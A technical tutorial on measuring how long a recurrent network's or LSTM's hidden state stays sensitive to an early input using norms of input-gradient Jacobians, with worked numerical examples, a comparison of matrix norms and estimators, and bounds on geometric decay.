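# Measuring how long a recurrent network's hidden state stays sensitive to an early input, using input-gradient norms

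## What does a recurrent network carry forward from its earlier inputs?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, after each element. The hidden state has a fixed size, say 200 numbers, whether the sequence has ten elements or ten thousand. When the network reaches the last element, any information it retains about the first must be stored in those 200 numbers.

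Transformers, which process all the elements of a sequence at once, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) describe a revival of interest in recurrent networks. They attribute it partly to faster algorithms and partly to evidence that transformers are worse at tracking a state over sequences of unbounded length.

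We can measure how long an early input keeps affecting a recurrent network's hidden state by taking the derivative of a later state with respect to that input and computing its norm. *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) proposed this as a measure of how much the network "remembers".

### The update, and what unrolling it shows

Nearly every recurrent network fits one formula:

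$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state just before it, and $\phi$ is a differentiable function with the same parameters at every step. The simplest common choice is the tanh network:

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

If the state has $d$ numbers and each input has $n$, then $U$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of recurrent weights, $W$ is a $d \times n$ matrix of input weights and $b$ is a vector of $d$ constants. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Papers use these letters differently, so a formula copied from one can be misread in another's notation. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2019) uses $W$ for the recurrent weights and $U$ for the input weights, while *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) uses $x$ for the state and $u$ for the input.

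The formula mentions only the current input. The earlier ones come in through $h_{t-1}$, and writing out three steps makes this visible:

$$h_1 = \tanh(U h_0 + W x_1 + b)$$
$$h_2 = \tanh(U h_1 + W x_2 + b)$$
$$h_3 = \tanh(U h_2 + W x_3 + b)$$

Substituting the first line into the second and the second into the third gives

$$h_3 = \tanh\big(U \tanh(U \tanh(U h_0 + W x_1 + b) + W x_2 + b) + W x_3 + b\big)$$

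So $h_3$ is a function of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with the starting state $h_0$ (usually zeros) held fixed. The input $x_1$ passes through three tanhs and two multiplications by $U$ to reach $h_3$, whereas $x_3$ passes through one tanh.

For example, in a network with a single hidden unit, where $U = 0.5$, $W = 1$, $b = 0$ and $h_0 = 0$, the input sequence 1, 0, 0 produces the states 0.762, 0.363 and 0.180. If the first input is 1.1 and the others stay the same, the states are 0.800, 0.380 and 0.188. The change of 0.1 in the first input changes the state by 0.039 after one step, 0.017 after two and 0.008 after three.

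### Jacobians and the chain rule

For a single unit, the derivative is the ratio of the change in the state to the tiny change in the input that caused it. When the state and input are vectors, the derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the rate at which the $r$-th component of the state changes as the $c$-th component of the input changes.

The most important Jacobian for a recurrent network is the state Jacobian $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$, which relates one state to the next. For the tanh network

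$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\, U$$

where $1 - h_t^2$ is the slope of tanh at each unit and "diag" places those slopes on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. Take two hidden units and

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

When $h_t$ is zero, both slopes are 1 and $J_t$ equals $U$. A small change in the old first unit then changes the new first unit by 0.3 times as much and the new second unit by 0.4 times as much. When $h_t = (0.8, 0)$, the first slope falls to 0.36, which reduces the 0.3 to 0.108 and leaves the second row unchanged. The weights stay fixed after training, but the Jacobian varies between steps and between sequences.

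The chain rule links the steps together:

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = J_3 \, J_2 \, \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x_1}$$

In the one-unit example the three factors are 0.484, 0.434 and 0.420, and their product is 0.088. For an input change of 0.1, this predicts a state change of 0.0088, while the true change is 0.0081. The two differ because a derivative is exact only for vanishingly small changes. For longer sequences, the chain rule adds more factors to the product, always with the latest step on the left, because swapping two matrices generally changes the result.

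### Measuring the size of a matrix

A 200-by-200 Jacobian is hard to compare with another one, so researchers reduce each to a single number, a norm. Three norms appear in this literature, and they give conflicting results often enough to matter.

Applying a two-by-two matrix to every vector of length one produces an ellipse whose half-axes have the matrix's singular values as their lengths. For the matrix $U$ above, these are 0.671 and 0.224. $U$ shrinks a vector along (1, 1) to 0.671 of its original length and one along (1, −1) to 0.224, so it preserves a change in the first direction three times better than a change in the second.

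- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector: 0.671 for $U$.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values. For $U$ it is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25} = 0.707$.
- The induced infinity norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. It gives the most by which the matrix can raise the largest entry of a vector. For $U$ the second row wins, with $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$.

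| Matrix (rows separated by a semicolon) | Spectral | Frobenius | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0 ; 0.4, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0 ; 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.6 ; 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.20 |

The middle matrix leaves every vector unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 1.41, so a Frobenius norm above 1 does not show that a matrix lengthens any vector. The last matrix reduces the Euclidean length of every vector, yet it turns (1, 1) into (1.2, 0), which raises the largest entry. Whether a network shrinks differences at a given step can therefore depend on the norm. This matters when reading the literature, because Miller and Hardt use the spectral norm for the tanh network and the infinity norm for the LSTM.

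All three norms obey $\lVert AB \rVert \le \lVert A \rVert \, \lVert B \rVert$, and most proofs about long sequences rely on this inequality. It can be very loose. For example, if $A$ keeps only the first coordinate of a vector and $B$ keeps only the second, each has spectral norm 1, but their product is the zero matrix.

### The LSTM and its two-part state

Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is the best-known attempt to make a recurrent network hold information for longer. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave it a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside the hidden state. In the version now in common use, and in the letters used above, the equations are:

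$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$z_t = \tanh(U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first three lines compute the gates, vectors of fractions that the network recalculates at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The vector $z_t$ holds new values that the network could store.

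The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry in the old cell state is kept, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of $z_t$ enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, which the gates at the next step and any layer above receive as input.

Suppose an LSTM cell holds 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate value is 0.5. The new cell state is $0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.85$. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state is $0.5 \times \tanh(1.85) \approx 0.48$. If the output gate is 0, the hidden state is 0, but the cell still holds 1.85.

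That last case explains why the full state of an LSTM is the pair $(c_t, h_t)$. Two LSTMs with identical hidden states and different cell states will diverge as soon as the output gate opens. Miller and Hardt define the LSTM's state as a vector of $2d$ numbers. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $h$ as a "fast" state that is completely replaced at each step and $c$ as a "slow" one that retains part of its own value. The state Jacobian of an LSTM is then a $2d \times 2d$ matrix with four blocks, which give the influence of old $c$ and old $h$ on new $c$ and new $h$. The block from old $c$ to new $c$ is diagonal, with entries $f_t$. A calculation that follows only $h$ from step to step omits that block, which is the path designed for long-term storage.

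The original design had no forget gate. The cell kept its old value with a fixed weight of 1, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added the input and output gates so that a single weight would not have to do conflicting jobs. Without an input gate, the same weight has to let one input into the cell and keep later, irrelevant inputs out. Without an output gate, the same weight has to read the cell at one moment and stop it from disturbing other units at another. A few years later, *Learning to forget* (2000) traced failures on long unsegmented streams to cell states that could grow without limit, and added the forget gate to fix them. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight altered versions over 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the tanh on the cell's output were its most critical components. Their standard version also lets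 the gates read the cell directly through peephole connections, which the equations above omit.

### Backpropagation through time

Training starts with a forward pass, in which the network runs through the sequence and the computer stores the state at every step. A loss function scores the outputs, and the algorithm then works backwards from the score, treating the unrolled network as one very deep network whose layers all share the same weights. At each step back, it multiplies the error signal by that step's Jacobian and calculates how a change to the weights at that step would have altered the loss. The sum of these terms over all steps is the gradient. The signal that reaches step $i$ from step $T$ has therefore been multiplied by the product $J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_{i+1}$, which also carries a small change at step $i$ forward to step $T$. Pascanu and colleagues describe these factors as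 transporting the error "in time". If the product is close to zero, the gradient contains almost no information about how step $i$ affected the result at step $T$. The 1997 LSTM avoided part of this calculation by cutting off error signals once they left a memory cell, and full backpropagation through time for LSTMs came later. The full method needs memory to store the values computed in the forward pass because, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, the backward pass uses them.

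### Why ask how long an input lasts?

Some tasks depend entirely on what the network retains from an early input. In one of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's tests, each sequence starts with x or y, continues with a fixed run of other symbols, and ends by repeating the first symbol. The network has to predict each next symbol. The last prediction is impossible without some trace of the first symbol, but the others are easy. With a delay of 100 steps, ordinary recurrent networks trained by backpropagation through time failed in all 18 trials, even after 5 million training sequences. The LSTM succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences on average. A related training method that follows the same gradient failed in every trial even at a delay of 10.

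A plain recurrent network may be able to hold a symbol for 100 steps despite those failures. On a similar published task, where the first few numbers decide the class and the rest are noise, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that picking weights at random until some worked was faster than any learning method with published results, including their own. Suitable weights were easy to find by chance, but gradient training took a long time to reach them.

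The copying task is one of two harder tasks that have become the standard tests. In the version from *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2015), the network reads ten symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of eight, then a long run of blanks and a marker, and must then output the ten symbols in order. The symbols carry 30 bits in total. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the number of bits and the length of the delay can be varied independently, so a network can fail because it stores too few bits or because it loses them before the delay ends.

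A network with no memory can output blanks and then guess the symbols, which gives an average loss of $10 \ln 8 / (T + 20)$ for a delay of $T$. This loss is 0.17 at a delay of 100 and 0.04 at 500, so a small loss on this task may mean that the network has learned nothing about the symbols. Arjovsky and colleagues found that an LSTM with 40 hidden units beat this baseline at a delay of 100 but not at the longer delays they tried. Their network, whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of every vector, solved the task at every delay up to 500.

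In the adding task, each element of the sequence is a pair: a random number between 0 and 1, and a marker that is 1 in exactly two places, one in each half of the sequence. The network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167. In the same experiments, the tanh network never did better than that at any length from 100 to 750, while the LSTM did. The correct sum depends on only two numbers out of hundreds, so a good network should be insensitive to the rest, whereas copying requires an exact record of the first ten steps. Dobson and Ragni still used both tasks in 2026.

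A score on such a task shows whether the whole system worked, but not at which step the state lost an input. It also doesn't show whether a failure occurred because the state lost the symbol or because the output layer failed to read it. Le and colleagues apply their derivative measure directly to the state. For a chosen final step $T$, it assigns one number to each earlier step $i$, and the lag is $T - i$.

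The symbols below keep the same meaning throughout, but two differ from notation in the literature. Le and colleagues write $c_{i,t}$ for the quantity called $G$ here. Miller and Hardt use $\lambda$ for a different quantity, the factor by which a network is guaranteed to shrink the distance between any two states.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $G(i,T)$ | Input contribution: the norm of $\partial h_T / \partial x_i$, the sensitivity of the state at step $T$ to the input at step $i$ |
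| $J_t$ | State Jacobian: the derivative of the recurrent state at step $t$ with respect to the state at step $t-1$; for an LSTM the state is the pair $(c, h)$ |
| $\lambda$ | Effective decay rate: the single number for which $\sum_{i=1}^{T} G(i,T) = G(T,T) \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lambda^{T-i}$ |
| $\lambda_c$ | Ratio bound: a constant said to satisfy $G(i-1,T) \le \lambda_c \, G(i,T)$ for every $i$ |
| $f_t$ | Forget gate of an LSTM: the fractions of the old cell state kept at step $t$ |
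| $c_t$ | Cell state of an LSTM at step $t$ |

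## How is an input's remaining influence defined and computed?

The input contribution, the measure that Le and colleagues proposed, is the norm of one matrix of derivatives:

$$G(i,T) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

If $G(i,T)$ is zero, Le and colleagues conclude that the state does not "remember" the input. But the derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, so a large change could still affect the state.

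With $d$ hidden units and $n$ numbers per input, $\partial h_T / \partial x_i$ is a $d \times n$ matrix. If the inputs are words, researchers differentiate with respect to the embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network, because a word itself can't be changed by a small amount.

### From the chain rule to a number

The three-step chain rule from the previous section extends to any lag. For $T > i$, the input $x_i$ can affect $h_T$ only through $h_{T-1}$, so $\partial h_T / \partial x_i = J_T \, \partial h_{T-1} / \partial x_i$. Repeating this back to $h_i$, where $x_i$ enters directly, gives

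$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{i+1} \, B_i, \qquad B_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_i}$$

The product contains $T - i$ Jacobians, one for each step of lag. For the tanh network, $B_i = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_i^2)\, W$.

Take the two-unit matrix $U$ from the previous section, with rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.5), and let each input be a single number that feeds only the first unit, so that $W$ is the column (1, 0). With $b = 0$, $h_0 = 0$ and the inputs 1, 0, 1, the forward run gives:

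| Step | Input | State $h_t$ | Slopes $1 - h_t^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.762, 0) | (0.420, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | (0.225, 0.296) | (0.950, 0.913) |
| 3 | 1 | (0.788, 0.233) | (0.378, 0.946) |

Multiplying each row of $U$ by the matching slope gives the two Jacobians we need:

$$J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.285 & 0 \\ 0.365 & 0.456 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.113 & 0 \\ 0.378 & 0.473 \end{pmatrix}$$

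The input factors are $B_1 = (0.420, 0)$, $B_2 = (0.950, 0)$ and $B_3 = (0.378, 0)$, written here as rows to save space. Then

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_3} = B_3 = (0.378,\ 0)$$
$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_2} = J_3 B_2 = (0.108,\ 0.359)$$
$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = J_3 J_2 B_1 = J_3\,(0.120,\ 0.153) = (0.014,\ 0.118)$$

The Euclidean lengths of these vectors are $G(3,3) = 0.378$, $G(2,3) = 0.375$ and $G(1,3) = 0.119$. The second input has almost as much influence as the third because the third input pushes the first unit onto the flat part of the tanh curve, weakening its own effect.

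In their derivation for the tanh network, Le and colleagues collect all the slope matrices on the left and write the rest as $U^{T-i} W$. This is valid only if the slope matrices commute with $U$, which they generally don't. In the example, this rearrangement would give 0.276 for $G(1,3)$, more than twice the true value.

We can confirm the true value without derivatives by changing the first input and rerunning the network. An input of 1.1 gives a final state of (0.7897, 0.2441), and an input of 0.9 gives (0.7870, 0.2204). Dividing the difference between these states by 0.2 gives a vector of length 0.1189, compared with 0.1185 from the chain rule. Comparing 1.1 only with the original input of 1 gives 0.109, which is 8 percent too low, so it's better to change the input in both directions. Smaller changes improve the match until rounding error dominates.

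### Running it on a real network

Software for automatic differentiation does the multiplication, and the usual procedure works backwards from the final state:

1. Fix the weights, the sequence, the starting state and the final step $T$. Switch off random elements such as dropout, which disables random units during training.
2. Run the network to step $T$ with every input marked as a variable to differentiate. Keep the computation graph, the software's record of the operations and the intermediate values.
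3. Run a backward pass from the first component of $h_T$ alone. It returns the derivative of that component with respect to every input, which is the first row of each of the $T$ matrices.
4. Do the same for the other $d - 1$ components, reusing the graph.
5. Stack the rows into $T$ matrices of size $d \times n$ and take the norm of each.

A single backward pass takes at most about four times as many operations as the function, according to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018). A network with 200 hidden units needs 200 passes, so computing one contribution profile can take as many operations as about 800 forward runs. The number of passes does not depend on sequence length, since each pass computes gradients for all the inputs, but the memory for the stored graph grows with every step.

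Forward-mode differentiation avoids that storage. It starts with $B_i$ and multiplies by $J_{i+1}$, $J_{i+2}$ and so on while the network runs. The computer can discard each intermediate result once it has processed the next layer (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) describes forward mode as building the Jacobian column by column and reverse mode as building it row by row. Forward mode therefore takes $n$ passes to compute one input's influence on every later state, while reverse mode takes $d$ passes to compute every earlier input's influence on one state.

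This difference is large for a full table of $G$ over all pairs of steps. Helfrich and Ye (2019), in *Eigenvalue Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks for Short Term Memory*, plotted such a table as a heat map for a network with 40 hidden units on an adding task of 50 steps. Reverse mode needs 40 passes for each of the 50 final steps, or 2,000 per sequence. Forward mode needs only two passes for each of the 50 inputs, or 100, because each input has two numbers.

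Long products can also exceed the range of computer arithmetic. A signal that halves at each step falls below the smallest normal single-precision number after 126 steps. In *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing*, Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues (2026) followed derivatives over 783 steps in a network whose hidden units communicate through a simulated wave medium, using double precision and rescaling the product at every step. They started from the derivative of a state with respect to an earlier state, without the factor $B_i$, so their results don't include how strongly the input weights affect the state.

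### Estimating the norm from random projections

If only the Frobenius norm matters, a few backward passes can replace the full set of $d$. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, developed the method for image classifiers, where they wanted to penalise large Jacobians during training. It uses a random vector $v$ of length one with as many entries as the output. Applied to a hidden state, the identity is

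$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_F^2 = d \;\, \mathbb{E}_v \left\lVert v^\top \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert^2$$

One backward pass from the scalar $v \cdot h_T$ gives the vector inside the norm on the right for every input. We then average that vector's squared length over $K$ random choices of $v$, multiply by $d$ and take the square root. One of Hoffman and colleagues' printed formulas omits the factor of $d$, although their algorithm includes it. For 200 hidden units, omitting it would make $G$ about 14 times too small. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) avoids the factor by drawing each entry of $v$ from a standard normal distribution.

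The error falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of projections, but its size also depends on the matrix's singular values. If one singular value dominates, the typical error in the squared norm is about 45 percent with 10 projections and 14 percent with 100. If 64 singular values are equal, 10 projections give an error of about 5 percent. Averaging over many sequences reduces the error further. Hoffman and colleagues found that a single projection per image, with 100 images per batch, trained a classifier almost as well as the exact calculation and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

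*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a way to estimate this influence without a backward pass. Applied to a recurrent network, the method adds Gaussian noise of small standard deviation $s$ to $x_i$, reruns the network, averages the squared change in $h_T$ over many draws and divides by $s^2$. Each input step needs its own reruns, so the method is better suited to checking a few steps than to measuring all of them.

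### Choices that change the result

The network and the input sequence determine the matrices $\partial h_T / \partial x_i$, but reducing these matrices to a curve requires several choices, which published studies have made differently.

The papers use different matrix norms. For plain networks, Le and colleagues allow any norm that satisfies $\lVert AB \rVert \le \lVert A \rVert \lVert B \rVert$, and for the LSTM they use the infinity norm. Helfrich and Ye use the spectral norm, and Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues use the Frobenius norm. When each input is a single number, the matrix has one column, so the spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. With 64-dimensional embeddings, the Frobenius norm can be up to eight times the spectral norm.

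The gap between the norms can also change with lag. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, tracked the largest singular value and the sum of all singular values in an LSTM language model. The sum fell faster, so it would give a higher estimate of the rate of forgetting. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, note that if memory means keeping the state as it is, the Jacobian's closeness to the identity matrix might be a better criterion than its size. For example, a Jacobian that rotates the state has a spectral norm of 1 but can change every entry.

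In an LSTM, an input's measured influence depends on whether the backward pass starts from the hidden state $h_T$ or the cell state $c_T$. A pass from $h_T$ follows every path back to the input, including those through the cell states. Verwimp and colleagues start from $c_T$, and the two results can differ greatly. In the earlier example of a cell holding 1.85 with an output gate of 0.5, the slope of tanh is 0.094, so only about a twentieth of a small change in the cell reaches the hidden state. A study of what the network stores should start from $c_T$ or the pair $(h_T, c_T)$, and a study of what it currently passes to the next layer should start from $h_T$. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) multiplies Jacobians of the full pair, then keeps the block that leads from an old cell state to the later hidden state, because the loss depends on $h$.

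Le and colleagues' formulas for the LSTM track only the hidden state from step to step, so their product generally differs from the result of automatic differentiation.

Verwimp and colleagues average the derivative matrices over all time steps in a corpus and then compute singular values. If an input raises a unit in one sentence and lowers it by the same amount in another, the two derivatives cancel and the average shows no influence. Taking the norm of each matrix before averaging keeps both effects, and by the triangle inequality the result is never smaller than the norm of the averaged matrix. However, averaging the matrices first shows which directions in the embedding space push the state the same way across many contexts, which averaging the norms cannot show. Verwimp and colleagues used their method to test how long a model retained the difference between singular and plural nouns.

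**Normalisation.** Dividing a profile by $G(T,T)$ sets its value at the most recent input to 1, which makes decay rates easier to compare. It also makes the whole curve depend on how the state responds to that input. The table below uses the three-step network again, with a last input of 1 or 2.

| Last input | $G(1,3)$ | $G(2,3)$ | $G(3,3)$ | $G(1,3)/G(3,3)$ | $G(2,3)/G(3,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
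| 1 | 0.119 | 0.375 | 0.378 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.360 | 0.062 | 1.90 | 5.80 |

The first input influences the final state almost equally in the two runs, but its normalised influence is six times higher in the second, because the larger last input has saturated the first unit and made $G(T,T)$ smaller. Averaging $G(T,T)$ over many sequences before dividing reduces this problem.

The Jacobians depend on the states, so each sequence has its own profile. Helfrich and Ye computed their profile on one mini-batch, while Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues took the geometric mean over 100 sequences. For two sequences with values of 1 and 0.001, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5 and the geometric mean is about 0.03. The arithmetic mean mostly reflects the few sequences with large values, while the geometric mean describes a typical sequence on a logarithmic scale.

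### Why raw values do not compare across networks

Suppose a network reads pixel values between 0 and 1. If we rescale the pixels to run from 0 to 255 and divide the input weights by 255, every hidden state and output stays the same. But a one-unit change in the input now has a smaller effect, so all values of $G$ fall by a factor of 255.

The hidden units have arbitrary scales too. In a network without a nonlinearity, $h_t = U h_{t-1} + W x_t$, we can multiply one hidden unit by 10 and adjust the weights into and out of it so that the outputs stay identical. This can change even the normalised profile. Suppose the first unit has an input weight of 1 and keeps half of its value at each step, while the second has an input weight of 0.1 and keeps 95 percent. At a lag of five steps, $G$ is 8 percent of its value at lag zero. If we multiply the second unit by 10, the figure becomes 55 percent.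 At long lags, $G$ shrinks by 5 percent per step in both versions, since only the slower unit still matters.

Learned embeddings add another arbitrary scale. Verwimp and colleagues compared a language model that learned its own embeddings with one that used embeddings trained separately on a larger corpus. For pronouns, the largest singular value at zero delay was 1.95 in the first model and 0.96 in the second. They rightly compared word classes only within each model, since the two sets of values refer to different vector spaces.

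One remedy is to multiply each column of the derivative matrix by the standard deviation of its input component and divide each row by the standard deviation of its hidden unit. The result doesn't change under any of these rescalings. The standard deviations must come from the same dataset as the sequences, and units that never vary have to be left out.

### State gradients and loss gradients

Many studies differentiate the loss or the output instead of the state. The two are related by one more factor:

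$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T} \, \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $L$ is a loss computed from the final state, and $\partial L / \partial h_T$ is a row of $d$ numbers. Because $L$ is a single number, one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every input. Ohno and Kumagai chose this gradient for that reason, as a proxy for the full Jacobian, which they considered computationally demanding.

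The extra factor depends on what the readout uses. If the output of the three-step network with inputs 1, 0, 1 is the value of the second hidden unit, its sensitivities to the three inputs are 0.118, 0.359 and 0, although the last input has the strongest effect on the state. If the output is instead the first unit of the same state, the sensitivities are 0.014, 0.108 and 0.378, and the first input's influence appears to have almost vanished.

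The loss also depends on the label and on the network's confidence. For a yes-or-no prediction with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output is the predicted probability minus the correct answer. This gradient is 500 times smaller for a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 than for one that gives it 0.5, even if the two networks' states are equally sensitive to every input. When the network makes a prediction at every step, as a language model does, the gradient of the total loss with respect to an input also sums contributions from all later steps, so it doesn't measure sensitivity at a single lag.

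In some networks, the current input can affect the output without passing through the hidden state. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) therefore limits its bound on output sensitivity to earlier inputs, which can affect the output only through the state.

With the spectral norm for $G$, the norm of the loss gradient is at most the norm of $\partial L / \partial h_T$ times $G(i,T)$. A large loss gradient is therefore good evidence that the state is sensitive to an input, but a small one may only mean that the readout is insensitive to the direction in which the input changes the state. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues plotted both gradients for their wave-based network and noted that the state gradient "does not depend on the loss, the readout, or the label".

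## Why does an input's influence shrink or grow geometrically in a plain network?

The simplest case is a network with no nonlinearity, $h_t = U h_{t-1} + W x_t$. Its state Jacobian equals $U$ at every step, whatever the inputs are, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} = U^{T-i}\, W$$

With one hidden unit, $U$ is a single number, and an input's influence is multiplied by $U$ at each step. If $U = 0.9$, about 0.5 percent of the initial influence remains after 50 steps ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). If $U = 1.1$, the influence grows 117-fold over 50 steps. Values closer to 1 only slow the change. A weight of 0.99 leaves 61 percent after 50 steps but 0.7 percent after 500.

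With several units, the eigenvalues of $U$ play the role of that number. An eigenvector is a direction that $U$ stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which $U$ scales it. Suppose a change in the input moves the state equally along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. After ten steps, the first part has shrunk to 0.35 of its size and the second to 0.001, so the largest eigenvalue determines the rate of decay from then on. Pascanu and colleagues used this argument to show that gradients in a linear network must vanish if the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is below 1. Gradients can explode only if the spectral radius is above 1 and the signal has some component along a growing direction.

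### A ceiling for networks with a nonlinearity

In a tanh network the Jacobian changes at every step, so we can't take powers of one matrix, but we can limit how large the product gets. Let $\gamma$ be the largest slope of the nonlinearity. It is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic function. Each state Jacobian is a diagonal matrix of slopes times $U$, so in the spectral norm

$$\lVert J_t \rVert \le \gamma \lVert U \rVert$$

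The input factor $B_i$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes times $W$, so its norm is at most $\lVert W \rVert$ for both functions. Applying $\lVert AB \rVert \le \lVert A \rVert \lVert B \rVert$ once for each factor gives

$$G(i,T) \le \lVert W \rVert \, (\gamma \lVert U \rVert)^{T-i}$$

The three-step network from the previous section has $\lVert U \rVert = 0.671$ and $\lVert W \rVert = 1$. Its ceilings at lags 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.67 and 0.45, while the measured contributions were 0.378, 0.375 and 0.119. The ceilings are about two to four times the measured values, but they hold for every possible input sequence. At a lag of 50 the ceiling is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the gradient with respect to the first input would be negligible for any input sequence.

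Pascanu and colleagues derived two conditions from the same inequality:

- If the largest singular value of $U$ is below $1/\gamma$, gradients vanish. The threshold is 1 for tanh and 4 for the logistic function.
- If gradients explode, the largest singular value must be above $1/\gamma$. The converse fails, because a matrix can exceed the threshold without causing an explosion.

A single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 shows the gap between the two conditions, because the same weight can make a small change grow or shrink depending on the unit's state. While the state is 0, the slope of tanh is 1 and a small change doubles at every step. With no input, a state slightly off 0 soon moves away and settles at 0.957 or −0.957, where the slope is 0.083 and a small change shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step.

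An exploding derivative also doesn't mean the input has a large effect on the state. If inputs hold that unit at exactly 0 for 50 steps, the derivative reaches about $10^{15}$, but the state still can't leave the range from −1 to 1. A tiny change grows only until it pushes the state onto a flat part of the activation curve.

**Eigenvalues are not enough.** The 2012 preprint by Pascanu and colleagues gives the nonlinear conditions in terms of the largest eigenvalue, although its proof bounds the norm. The version published in 2013 has the largest singular value instead. The correction matters, because the eigenvalue version is false. Take a tanh network with

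$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues have absolute value 0.71, so in a linear network with this matrix, the effect of an early input fades quickly. Now suppose the first unit has a bias of 2 and the second a bias of 10, the inputs are zero and the starting state is (0, 1). The large bias saturates the second unit, so its slope is almost zero, while the first unit stays near 0, where its slope is 1. The Jacobian then has rows of approximately (1.5, −2) and (0, 0), and a small change in the first unit grows by half at every step. Over 20 steps it grows about 3,300-fold, whereas the linear network would shrink it to 0.0015 times its original size. In the linear network, feedback from the second unit counteracts changes in the first, and saturation removes that feedback.

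Checking the eigenvalues of each Jacobian separately doesn't solve the problem. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, write that the product converges to zero when the spectral radius of the Jacobian stays below a constant smaller than 1. This is true if the Jacobian is the same at every step. Suppose instead that it alternates between

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

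All the eigenvalues are zero, but the norm of the product doubles at every step. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their analysis, which freezes the Jacobian at one step and studies its eigenvalues. They treat the result as a necessary but not sufficient condition for stable gradients.

The decay in a nonlinear network still tends to look geometric. For one unit, the influence is a product of one factor per step, so its natural logarithm is a sum of one term per step. If those terms average −0.1 over a long sequence, the influence falls by about 10 percent per step, even though some steps may increase it. Networks with many units behave similarly at long lags if the statistics of the inputs stay the same throughout. A single rate may not describe the whole curve well.

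### Where the analysis came from

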